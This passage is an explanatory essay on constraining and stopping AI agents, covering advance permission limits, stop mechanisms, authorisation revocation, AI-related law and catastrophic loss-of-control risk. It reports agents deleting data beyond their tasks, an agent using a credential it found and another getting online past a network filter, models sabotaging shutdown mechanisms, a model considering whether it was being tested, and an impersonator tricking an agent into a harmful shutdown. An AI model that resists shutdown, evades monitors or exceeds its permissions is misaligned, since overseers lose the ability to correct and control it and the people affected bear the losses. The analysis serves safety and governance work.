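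People's reluctance to commit to limits in advance left private information exposed. The agent never needed to read it for the assigned tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of that overreach without interfering with the work. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, while 23 chose "ask". The agent succeeded in 36 of its 70 attempts to read bank transactions or private messages.

Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote their rules, and "ask" was a reasonable choice for the other categories. Someone who had banned all spending would have blocked the airport ride they wanted the agent to book. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known person while still asking about new recipients. These might be easier to commit to, but the study did not test them. The study does give good reason not to rely on ordinary users to write the limits that prevent permanent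 harm, at least when their choices are this broad. A bank or software company could set strict defaults, and users could loosen the ones that got in their way.

Software also has to translate a rule such as "never delete" into blocks on particular tools. The study used fixed translations that Yan had checked, but a separate test gave the job to a language model. On a set of 120 tools that included many deliberately difficult ones, the model failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. When a model does the translation, whether a user's rule holds depends on how well the model interprets each tool's description.

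### Limits in the model's own conduct

Developers also try to train restraint into the model. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly favours judgement over fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, explain that rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw but make sense when errors would be serious enough "that predictability and evaluability become critical". By that reasoning, actions that could cause permanent losses are good candidates for firm rules.

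Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude to handle everyday uncertainty by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing. It quotes the constitution's preference for "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". An agent can do this only if it knows what its user would count as a side effect, which incomplete instructions often don't specify.

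These texts describe how the developers want a model to behave, but they cannot stop a tool call. Askell and Carlsmith themselves warn that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Even a model inclined to pause does so only when it sees a reason to. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the newest models never cancelled a reservation when they could tell that two matched, but nearly always cancelled one when the search tool hid the second.

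Good training can make harmful decisions rarer, including some that preset limits on authority would allow. For example, a trained model may hesitate before deleting a folder full of signed contracts, even if no rule mentions contracts and its limits permit the deletion. Preset limits restrict the damage from the harmful decisions that remain.

### When the authorised act is a strike

With an autonomous weapon, the act that people authorise is itself irreversible. A company can forbid an agent to delete files and still have it tidy a drive. Limits on a weapon can't rule out the irreversible act in this way, because striking is the weapon's purpose. They can only restrict what it strikes, when and where.

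Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban those that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. For the rest, it recommends restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of a weapon's use, and keeping the weapon away from places where civilians are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off, so it does not treat these limits as a substitute for watching.

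Limits on duration and area keep the commander's judgement valid. Suppose a commander confirms that only military vehicles are using a stretch of road, then releases a weapon that will search for vehicles there. Ten minutes later, that judgement is probably still sound. By the next day, families fleeing the fighting may be on the same road. If the weapon searches a larger area, civilians may be there from the start, because the commander can't have checked all of it.

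The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Both have argued that existing humanitarian law already applies to them, and American officials have added that autonomy could spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. Greater accuracy is a reason not to ban all such weapons, but it is a weak objection to limits on time and area, since an accurate weapon can still be accurate within them. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, but it doesn't specify how long, or over how large an area, an earlier check remains valid. States that want a treaty see this as the gap in existing law.

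American policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the researcher Burak Oktenli argues that the policy sets this requirement without supplying a mechanism for meeting it. If a weapon acts by default while a person watches, any strike it completes before that person can react was not really authorised.

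Oktenli proposes that the weapon pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation doesn't arrive in time. A separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI system doesn't control, would enforce this. The system's freedom to act would depend on the target. It could reposition itself or collect more sensor data on its own, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

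This is one researcher's design, and the article reports no test of it. Its default of holding fire is right for a weapon hunting for targets, because the weapon can usually strike later but can't reverse a mistaken strike. It is harder to defend for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where a few seconds' delay can also kill people. An enemy who can jam communications could also disarm the weapon by blocking every authorisation. Oktenli answers the general complaint about speed by arguing that commanders won't send an autonomous system into a fight unless they can limit what it may do.

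### What a tight limit costs

The main objection to advance limits is that a ceiling low enough to prevent all permanent harm would also rule out much of the useful work, while a higher one could still allow some permanent harm. Zhang and Zhang accept this as a central limitation of their proposal.

The known incidents are kinder to limits than this suggests. For each of four cases described earlier, a fairly simple limit would probably have prevented the loss:

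| Incident | Limit | Work the agent could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Home directory, December 2025 | Changes allowed only in the project folder | None |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Test environment only, with no other credentials within reach | None for that job |
| Live database, July 2026 | Work on a copy of the database | Applying its changes to the live site |
| Linked files, September 2026 | Originals set to read-only | None |

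In three of the four cases, the agent caused the harm somewhere its task gave it no reason to change anything. Blocking changes there would have taken some effort to set up, but would not have prevented any useful work. The developer in the September case had stated the right limit, but only as an instruction. If the agent had run under an account that could read the originals but not delete them, Windows would have blocked the deletions that reached them through the links.

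These limits are much easier to choose after a loss than before it. The incidents that reach the news may also be the ones that such limits could most easily prevent, since a deletion outside the project is an obvious mistake.

The objection is much stronger when the consequential action is the task itself. Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs gives a rough idea of how many tasks such limits would affect. Their gate would have held at least one action for approval in 651 of the 770 successful harmless runs, or about 85%. If it had forbidden those actions instead, none of the 651 runs could have finished in the same way. That figure overstates the effect of excluding only irreversible harm, because the gate also covered actions that somebody could compensate for, such as cancelling a booking for a fee. But an agent that may draft emails but not send them, or choose a flight but not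 book it, leaves the last step of such tasks to a person.

A company can make this choice easier by limiting the size of the harm instead of its kind. Some payments by the agent with the prepaid card may be final, but the company has decided in advance that it can afford to lose €5,000. This works well for money, computing time and numbers of files, where each unit matters about as much as the next, but badly for information and unique objects. A limit of five deletions a day protects most of a shared drive, but the signed contracts could be among the five files deleted. A limit of one email a day still allows the agent to send a patient's diagnosis to an employer.

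A ceiling can therefore replace watching where the principal could accept the worst outcome it allows. The file-tidying agent can meet this condition if it may only move files within folders that the same people can already open, and the company keeps a record of where each file was. An agent that sends patients their test results can't meet it, because a limit on recipients would keep the results away from employers but wouldn't stop the agent from telling the right patient that a dangerous tumour is harmless.

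## What harm can an interruption still prevent?

A hospital whose agent sends patients their test results can't set a limit low enough to make every permitted outcome acceptable. It can still plan to switch the agent off when something goes wrong, but how much this protects patients depends mainly on whether it can stop the agent before the harm happens.

### The timing condition

Suppose the agent begins to mix up results at nine in the morning. A person or program has to notice, somebody has to decide to stop the agent, and the stop has to take effect. An interruption prevents a harm only if:

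time to detect + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm is final

The time available to prevent harm is measured from when the harmful action begins. A stop at 9.20 is too late for a patient who has already read a false all-clear and left for a month abroad, but it protects everyone whose message was due later. Whether a stop comes in time depends on the message, so one that is too late for the first patient can still be well worth having.

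Engineers who design chemical plants make the same comparison. In the standards for industrial safety systems, the *process safety time* is the period between a fault and the accident it would cause if the safety system did nothing. If a stuck valve would burst a vessel in 60 seconds, an automatic shutdown prevents the accident only if it finishes within that time. A common rule of thumb allows the safety system half the process safety time, to leave a margin for error.

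A plant's designers can estimate the process safety time in advance from the physics of the vessel. An agent has no single process safety time, because it may spend an hour on harmless edits and then make a deletion that becomes permanent within seconds. A company that wants to rely on interruption therefore has to consider the fastest serious harm the agent's permissions allow.

The time it takes to decide depends partly on who has the authority to stop the work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how California changed its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Employers must now let any employee recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge of the unit can order one. If the night nurse who spots a wrong test result has to find a manager before anyone can stop the agent, finding the manager adds to the delay.

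### How fast a stop can be

In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping work on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a job has to request each new piece of output from the model, and that once somebody marks the job as stopped, the system refuses its next request. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache in the step that checks permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, every request is refused until the service returns.

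Even 35 seconds is slow compared with the deletions described earlier. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a 35-second stop would have come too late even if somebody had ordered it when the deletion began.

The September deletion lasted longer. It removed about 48,000 working files in 103 seconds, or roughly 466 a second if the pace was even. The number a stop could have saved falls quickly as the delay grows:

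| Delay before the deletion stops | Files lost | Files saved |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, with the order given at once | 16,300 | 31,700 |
| 65 seconds, with 30 seconds to notice and decide | 30,300 | 17,700 |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,000 | 0 |

These figures compare only speeds, because the systems were different. Control Room covers OpenAI's own research jobs, while the September deletion happened on a developer's computer and the PocketOS deletion on Railway's servers. The same kind of halt might have saved nothing in either case, because it only cuts off the model's output. A clean-up script reportedly deleted the September files, and a running script doesn't need more output from the model. At PocketOS, the agent had already sent its one request. Somebody would have had to stop the script or get Railway to stop the deletion.

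The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to detect a problem and decide to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

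That agent was bypassing a restriction, not using a permission it had, but the timing works the same way. A 35-second halt, ordered as soon as the employee acknowledged the alert, would have ended the run about 16 minutes after the first question instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. Detection would have taken up most of those 16 minutes, and an instant halt would have saved only another 35 seconds.

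### Giving the stop more time

A company can also delay the point at which harm becomes irreversible. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before deleting a storage volume. That delay would have given PocketOS two days to stop the deletion instead of nine seconds.

A limit on speed has a similar effect. If the developer's computer had let the agent's programs delete at most ten files a second, the September deletion would have taken 80 minutes, and stopping it after 35 seconds would have kept the loss to 350 files. Deleting the 7,300 files the developer did want gone would have taken only about 12 minutes.

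The speed limit has to apply to the file deletions themselves. A limit on the agent's tool calls would not have slowed the September deletion, because a single call can start a script that removes thousands of files. A speed limit also doesn't help when a single step does all the damage, such as deleting a storage volume or publishing a password. In those cases, only a delay before the step takes effect gives anyone time to intervene.

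### Effects that continue after the stop

Stopping an agent may not stop work it has already started. The agent may have scheduled a job for midnight, placed an order that a supplier is processing, or handed part of the task to another agent that has its own credential. Two papers from September 2026 examine what must happen before a company can safely say that an agent's authority has ended.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a message for a program on another machine and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the program on the other machine can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

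Each sign that the agent has stopped is accurate but covers only part of the work:

| What the company sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms the cancellation | The service has accepted or attempted it | Work already under way may finish |
| The agent's program exits | One program has ended | Tasks it started elsewhere continue |
| The issuer revokes the token | Nobody can use that token for new requests | Other credentials derived from it may work, and so may requests already accepted |
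| One provider has nothing left to do | That provider's own work is finished | A message may be on its way to or from another provider |

The company can't simply shut down everything the agent touched, because the program that reads the queue may also be doing legitimate work for another department, with separate permission. Zhu and Wang propose retiring one particular source of authority and having every provider reject new effects that depend on it, while work with independent permission continues. The system then accounts for every outstanding task and message. If a provider can't show that it has closed its part, the result is "indeterminate", even after a long silence.

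In tests, the system still accepted a late effect when the company only cancelled the task or only retired its authority centrally. When the providers also rejected effects from the retired authority, the late effect failed, even after a restart. These were small software tests with no real outside providers. In practice, the method needs cooperation from every service the agent uses, and many services offer no way to confirm that nothing is pending.

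Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found a similar gap in Kafka, a widely used system for passing data between programs. Kafka runs on a group of servers, each of which checks whether a program has permission to write. The researcher traced one request through the following steps:

1. A program with permission to write sends a request, and a server authorises it.
2. The researcher pauses the request before the server writes the data.
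3. An administrator removes the permission, and every server in the group applies the change.
4. The researcher lets the paused request continue, and the server writes the data.

All the servers had the new rule, so any new request would have failed. But the old request had already passed the permission check, and the server didn't check again before writing. Santos-Grueiro calls the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect its *effect frontier*. Here the frontier was the write, which came after the revocation appeared complete.

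The paper's remedy is a gate that blocks new requests and withholds confirmation of the revocation until earlier requests have finished. In tests on one version of Kafka, it worked for the kind of write studied and didn't block unrelated requests. However, the gate makes the confirmation reliable by letting the old write finish first, so an administrator who revoked the permission to stop that write would still be too late.

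Santos-Grueiro found related gaps in other systems. NATS, another messaging system, can report that it has no stored or pending messages even though work it has already handed out can still send new ones. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how often revocation leaves harmful work running. They do show that a company should test a stop by looking for later effects, not just by checking that the agent shows no activity.

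### Where to stop an agent, and what a stop can break

Perez identifies six places where somebody could halt an agent:

- the model;
- its connections to tools;
- the server that runs the agent's program;
- the servers that run the model;
- the processors;
- the power supply.

Different companies often control an AI agent's tools, model and power supply, and halting any one of them leaves something running. If a company cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. If the model stops producing output, tool calls it has already issued may still go through. Cutting the power can destroy the records people need to work out what happened.

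The organisation whose systems an agent is acting on can sometimes interrupt the action too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. Railway could likewise have delayed the deletion at PocketOS without any access to the agent, because Railway was carrying out the deletion.

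A sudden stop can also cause damage. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where cutting the power mid-reaction may release gas that the process was containing, so operators shut down in a set order. An agent stopped halfway through moving a booking system to a new database may leave reservations split between the old database and the new one. It would be safer to let the agent finish the current batch first, unless that batch is causing the harm.

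The system also has to check who is giving the order. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, but it also deleted its files and gave the stranger its administrative privileges. A stop that is easy to reach is useful in an emergency, but this one let an outsider cause permanent loss.

### Pausing, redirecting and reversing

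In May 2026, Singapore brought together AI developers, government safety institutes, academics and others to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, people must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse what an agent does at any point, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the controls.

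Under the consensus, developers should put the controls outside the agent's reasoning and let people redirect an agent without abandoning the whole task. They should also provide milder measures than termination, such as slowing, pausing or isolating the agent. The organisation deploying the agent decides how serious a problem must be to trigger each measure.

Milder measures can shorten the time needed to decide whether to intervene. An employee who can pause an agent for five minutes needs much less evidence to act than one whose only option is to throw away a night's work. If the alarm is false, the agent resumes and the company has lost five minutes. A pause is therefore especially useful when the first signs of trouble are ambiguous.

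Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting it and, when necessary, reversing its effects there, which goes further than most ideas of a stop button. The responsible party may be the organisation using the agent, the company whose platform it runs on, or both, so they would need to agree in advance who does what. Otherwise a customer may wait more than a day to learn whether recovery is possible, as PocketOS did.

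Nobody can meet this duty for every effect, since some effects can't be undone. The duty is still useful because it gives companies a reason to save copies before anything goes wrong.

### Whether the agent resists the stop

The formal study of interruptible agents began with *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether a system that learns from rewards would learn to avoid interruptions. That is a different question from what harm an interruption can still prevent.

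"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying boxes in earns a larger reward, but when it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it indoors. Suppose a day's work is worth 10 outside and 6 inside, but rain cuts off the reward on half of the days outside. Outdoor work then earns the robot an average of only 5 a day, so it learns to stay inside even when the weather is dry. A more capable learner might find a way to disable the switch.

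Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. This depends on how the learner calculates the value of an action. Q-learning, a common method, uses the best action available at the next step, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. It can therefore still learn that outdoor work is worth 10. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so the interruptions lower its estimate, but a small change makes it safely interruptible.

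This result concerns what an agent learns from interruptions, not whether a stop arrives in time. An agent that never resisted interruption could still have deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. The two problems can occur together, though, when an agent delays its own shutdown.

Experiments with language models have found resistance of this kind. Perez cites tests of 13 models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. In a separate test based on realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16%. A stronger instruction is not a dependable remedy, since most models in the first set of tests resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was placed in the standing instructions, which rank above a user's messages.

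People can stop an agent without the model's cooperation. If somebody revokes the credential that the agent's software uses, the file server will reject the software's next call whatever the model writes. This works only if the agent can't restore the credential or find another one. PocketOS's agent, for example, found another credential.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often people have stopped AI systems that caused harm. Two language models from different developers independently coded about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database. Perez then excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%.

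The share that somebody did stop was higher for more autonomous systems:

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act as agents | 883 | 18% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Systems that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% |

The trend remained after Perez adjusted for the type of harm. It may mean that institutions are warier of autonomous systems, or that those systems do things that more obviously need to be stopped. The trend doesn't show that autonomy makes a system easier to stop. Perez reports this finding with caution because autonomy was among the things the two models agreed on least.

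Most stops in these data halted the use of a system rather than a particular action. Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests counts as a stop, although it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian and could only have prevented further deaths. The coding can be hard to follow. A shopping centre also withdrew its security robots within days of one colliding with a child, but this didn't count as a stop because the harm was already complete.

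Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical control that worked in real time. The rest happened because a company withdrew its own system, a government agency or court intervened, or a provider cut off a service. Those routes can take days or years, which may be quick enough to limit the harm from a biased system that scores new people every week, but is too slow to prevent a deletion.

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. That split depends partly on treating deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

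For autonomous systems the pattern reversed, and technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about agents that manage files or payments. The database also includes few cases where a stop worked so well that nobody reported an incident. The 80% figure therefore describes known harms and is not the failure rate of stop buttons.

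### What the law requires

Perez reviewed forty sets of rules on AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two measures each from China and South Korea. The count includes enacted laws that aren't yet in force.

Even these seven differ widely in what they stop. The California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content, but other customers can keep using the same system. Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running.

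Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including some used in areas such as employment and essential services. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, though reversing an output doesn't always reverse its effects.

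The article sets no maximum time for the halt, and Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. No public authority can order anyone to press the stop button. Authorities can withdraw a system from the market, but that takes much longer.

The duties for high-risk systems also start later than the Act itself. The original schedule set August 2026 for most of them, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so a company needs to check the date for its own type of system. An agent that only tidies a company's shared files would normally fall outside Article 14.

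The other two laws rely more on public officials. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets government agencies demand a suspension. Both powers could limit a harm that continues for days, but not one as fast as the September deletion, which took 103 seconds.

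In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. A rival Senate proposal would leave that decision to the companies. Stan reports that California's governor signed an order in September telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The checks are the most useful part because a stop mechanism can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did that same week.

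### What sets off a stop

A stop also fails if nobody uses it. Perez describes how a man fell on an escalator at a railway station near Boston in February 2026 and his clothing caught in the steps. Passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the emergency button beside them, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

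People can also fail to decide to interrupt an action, even when they have the authority, training and controls to do it. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

Nobody may be watching when an agent makes a mistake. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt more often than beginners, but only while they are following the work. If a company runs an agent overnight and nobody checks it until morning, a mistake can go undetected for eight hours, and a 35-second halt makes almost no difference.

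A program can do the monitoring instead of a person. OpenAI links Control Room to models that examine the reasoning and actions of other models and can pause a job directly if they find a serious problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, according to TechSpot. That is probably much cheaper than employing people to read everything, but it is still continuous oversight.

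Suppose a hospital's agent is about to send 160 patients the wrong test results. If it sends 20 an hour from nine to five, a monitor that notices the mix-up and halts the agent within 16 minutes would stop all but about five of the messages. The hospital could then warn the patients who received those five, though one of them might already have acted on the wrong result. If the agent instead sent all 160 at nine o'clock, the same monitor would halt it too late to stop any of them. Spreading the messages over the day delays some results by up to eight hours, which the hospital could reasonably accept.

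## Does the answer change when the harm would be catastrophic?

If a hospital's AI agent sends five patients the wrong results, the hospital can warn them, compensate them and change how it runs the agent, because the hospital and nearly everyone around it are unharmed. A large enough catastrophe would leave nobody unharmed enough to respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three of the worst outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any realistic way to influence the long-term future. They also insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt.

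Most conceivable disasters would be smaller. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade losses of control over AI by how many people they harm and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" falls below the US government's threshold for national-level events, and all the deletions described earlier would count as deviations. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with much effort and expense, while a "strict" one ends in extinction.

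### What is missing at this scale

Most of the safety measures described so far were introduced after someone had suffered a loss. Railway extended its deletion delay after the PocketOS incident, and California changed its refinery rules after a fire. That can't happen if an accident leaves no one to improve the system, so the lessons have to come from near misses and smaller accidents. Stix and colleagues say it is an open question which small failures are warnings of large ones.

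Compensation also becomes impossible. An insurer can pay for a burnt house because most of its customers' houses did not burn that year, and the prepaid card with €5,000 on it protects a company because the rest of its money is somewhere else. If the damage reaches everyone, nobody is left unharmed to pay for repairs or to lend the survivors engineers and food.

Shared models make this worse, because copies of one model can all fail at once. If one hospital's agent fails badly, that hospital can send its patients to others, but if they all run the same model with the same fault, there may be nowhere to send them. Stix and colleagues give a harmless example of such a fault. When users asked some older OpenAI models what a certain rare string of characters meant, the models explained the word "distribute".

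These differences also upset the usual way of deciding how much to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the average cost of an agent's action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. In the book's examples, if h is about a third of c, the cheapest choice is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed. If h is 80% of c, the unreviewed share falls to 8%, and once h exceeds c, the company should review everything.

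Catastrophic harm crosses that line even at tiny probabilities. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and each action has a 1 in 100 billion chance of causing it, h is $10, far more than a quick review costs. But the formula assumes that review removes all of the harm. A reviewer as unreliable as Anthropic's testers, who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, would leave an expected loss of $8.64 per action. For most actions, taking the decision away from the agent would make more sense than paying somebody to approve each action.

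The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance is 1 in 10 trillion, h falls to 10 cents and the review costs more than it can be expected to save. No record of past catastrophes can show which figure is right. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because people underestimate the expected cost of catastrophic losses.

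### How permissions widen

Suppose a company that runs a regional electricity grid starts using an agent to forecast demand. The forecasts are good, so engineers let it recommend switching operations and then carry out the small ones. After a year without trouble, it handles faults at night, and the company cuts the night shift. Later somebody lets it renew its own credentials, because expired ones have twice delayed a repair. Each decision is reasonable and each permission is valid, but one bad sequence of commands could now black out the region, and the people who knew how to restore power by hand have left.

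Shu and Wei describe the same progression in general terms. The system starts by making recommendations, then takes low-risk actions, gains access to more tools, and finally manages its own credentials. The benefit of each step is easy to see, but the loss of control is harder to notice because it is spread across all of them. The process becomes hard to reverse as staff, procedures and other software adapt to the agent.

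Stix and colleagues call the end of this process a *state of vulnerability*. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of their report, defines it as a condition in which an advanced system has, or could get by itself, enough capability, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a bounded or strict loss of control. This state can exist before anything has gone wrong. People may create it through their own choices, as the grid company did, or an AI system may create it by getting around its limits.

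The report recommends three levers for staying out of it:

| Lever | What it covers | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | The setting and the job | The agent plans maintenance but has no part in running the grid |
| Affordances | The means of acting within its reach | It has no connection to the control system |
| Permissions | What it may do with those means | It can read the state of the grid but not change it |

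The main attraction of these restrictions is that nobody has to predict how capable or well-behaved a model will be before using them. However, Stix and colleagues expect them to weaken, because they make an agent less useful and competitors will be tempted to drop them. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

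They then argue that a society in a state of vulnerability should expect a disaster eventually. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system pursues something its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction. Nobody can prove that either will never happen, so each deployment is a "roll of the dice".

That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A constant 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century. But if safeguards improved enough to halve the risk every year, the total would stay below 2% however long the state lasted. People could also leave the state by withdrawing permissions. Stix and colleagues reach their conclusion by applying the precautionary principle to outcomes nobody can rule out. That is a reason to prepare for disaster, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. Their account also leaves out disasters that happen without a malfunction.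 Sienicki and Sienicki point out that harmful human use may begin with a system working as intended.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape human control, think that widening a system's authority gradually protects against harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system must prove reliable in less critical work long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. A system that took commands too literally would fail at that earlier work.

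This argument is good for common errors but much weaker for rare ones. If the grid agent works for 1,000 days without a serious mistake, that record rules out (with 95% confidence) only a daily risk above about 0.3%, or roughly one serious mistake a year. The record also comes from easier work than the agent will do next.

Good behaviour in tests may not carry over either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that its model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This was especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and note that better AI also helps developers detect it. They may be right, but a company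 deciding whether to give a grid agent another permission needs detection that already works.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI in software security, treats each widening of an agent's limits as a governance decision, recorded against the person who made it. A record wouldn't stop the grid company from taking a bad step, but somebody would have to look at the agent's total authority and sign for it.

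### Keeping irreversible decisions out of AI's hands

Shu and Wei want the widening to stop at fixed points. They argue that nobody can prove an advanced system always correct, so safety should mean controlling who can do irreversible things. They propose three boundaries:

- AI has no authority to carry out irreversible decisions, such as using force, shutting down critical infrastructure or releasing software that spreads by itself.
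- AI has no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, energy controls, large computing clusters and privileged credentials.
- AI's power to expand its own permissions and abilities grows no faster than a rate that outsiders fix and review.

To say what the boundaries achieve, they define two quantities for every person, institution or AI system that makes decisions:

decision-energy density = decisions per unit of time × average impact × number of places where each takes effect

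control mass = decision-energy density × share of decisions that take effect without substantive outside reversal

"Energy" is a metaphor here, and the "sovereign" is whoever has the largest control mass. According to the *boundary stabilisation theorem*, if all three boundaries hold at all times, each AI system's control mass has an upper limit lower than the control mass of the most powerful institution under human control. People therefore stay in charge even if the AI sometimes errs.

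The theorem fails as stated. Suppose an AI system makes a million small, reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 in one place, and 90% take effect without reversal. Its control mass is 900,000. A human board makes ten irreversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1,000 in ten places, and all of them take effect. The board's control mass is 100,000. Every boundary can hold in this example, yet the AI system has nine times the board's control mass.

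Shu and Wei's proof avoids this by considering only the areas that matter for sovereignty, such as irreversible decisions. But the ban on AI authority over those decisions already sets the AI's control mass there to zero. Any human institution with some authority there will have a control mass above zero, so the theorem mostly restates its assumption.

The limit on self-expansion has a different gap, because it caps the rate of growth but not the level reached. An AI system whose authority to expand itself grew each week by 1% of its starting level would double that authority in 100 weeks without breaking the limit. A fixed ceiling, like the one Zhang and Zhang propose for a single grant, would close the gap. Even then, people could raise the system's control mass by giving it more computing power, since in Shu and Wei's model the number of decisions grows with computing power.

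This boundary is also becoming harder to draw in practice. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) examines AI companies' use of AI to automate their own research. If a model writes much of the code that trains its successor and an engineer approves it, it is hard to tell how much of the new model's power the old one produced.

All three boundaries depend on people knowing what to put behind them. A government would need a complete list of irreversible decisions, but specialists disagree even about whether sending an email belongs on one. Some dangers would never appear on such a list. The grid company could have reversed each permission at the time it gave it. Permanent disempowerment could happen in the same way, through thousands of delegations that were each reversible at first, until people lost the skills and institutions they needed to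 take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment while people keep real decision rights and can replace the system.

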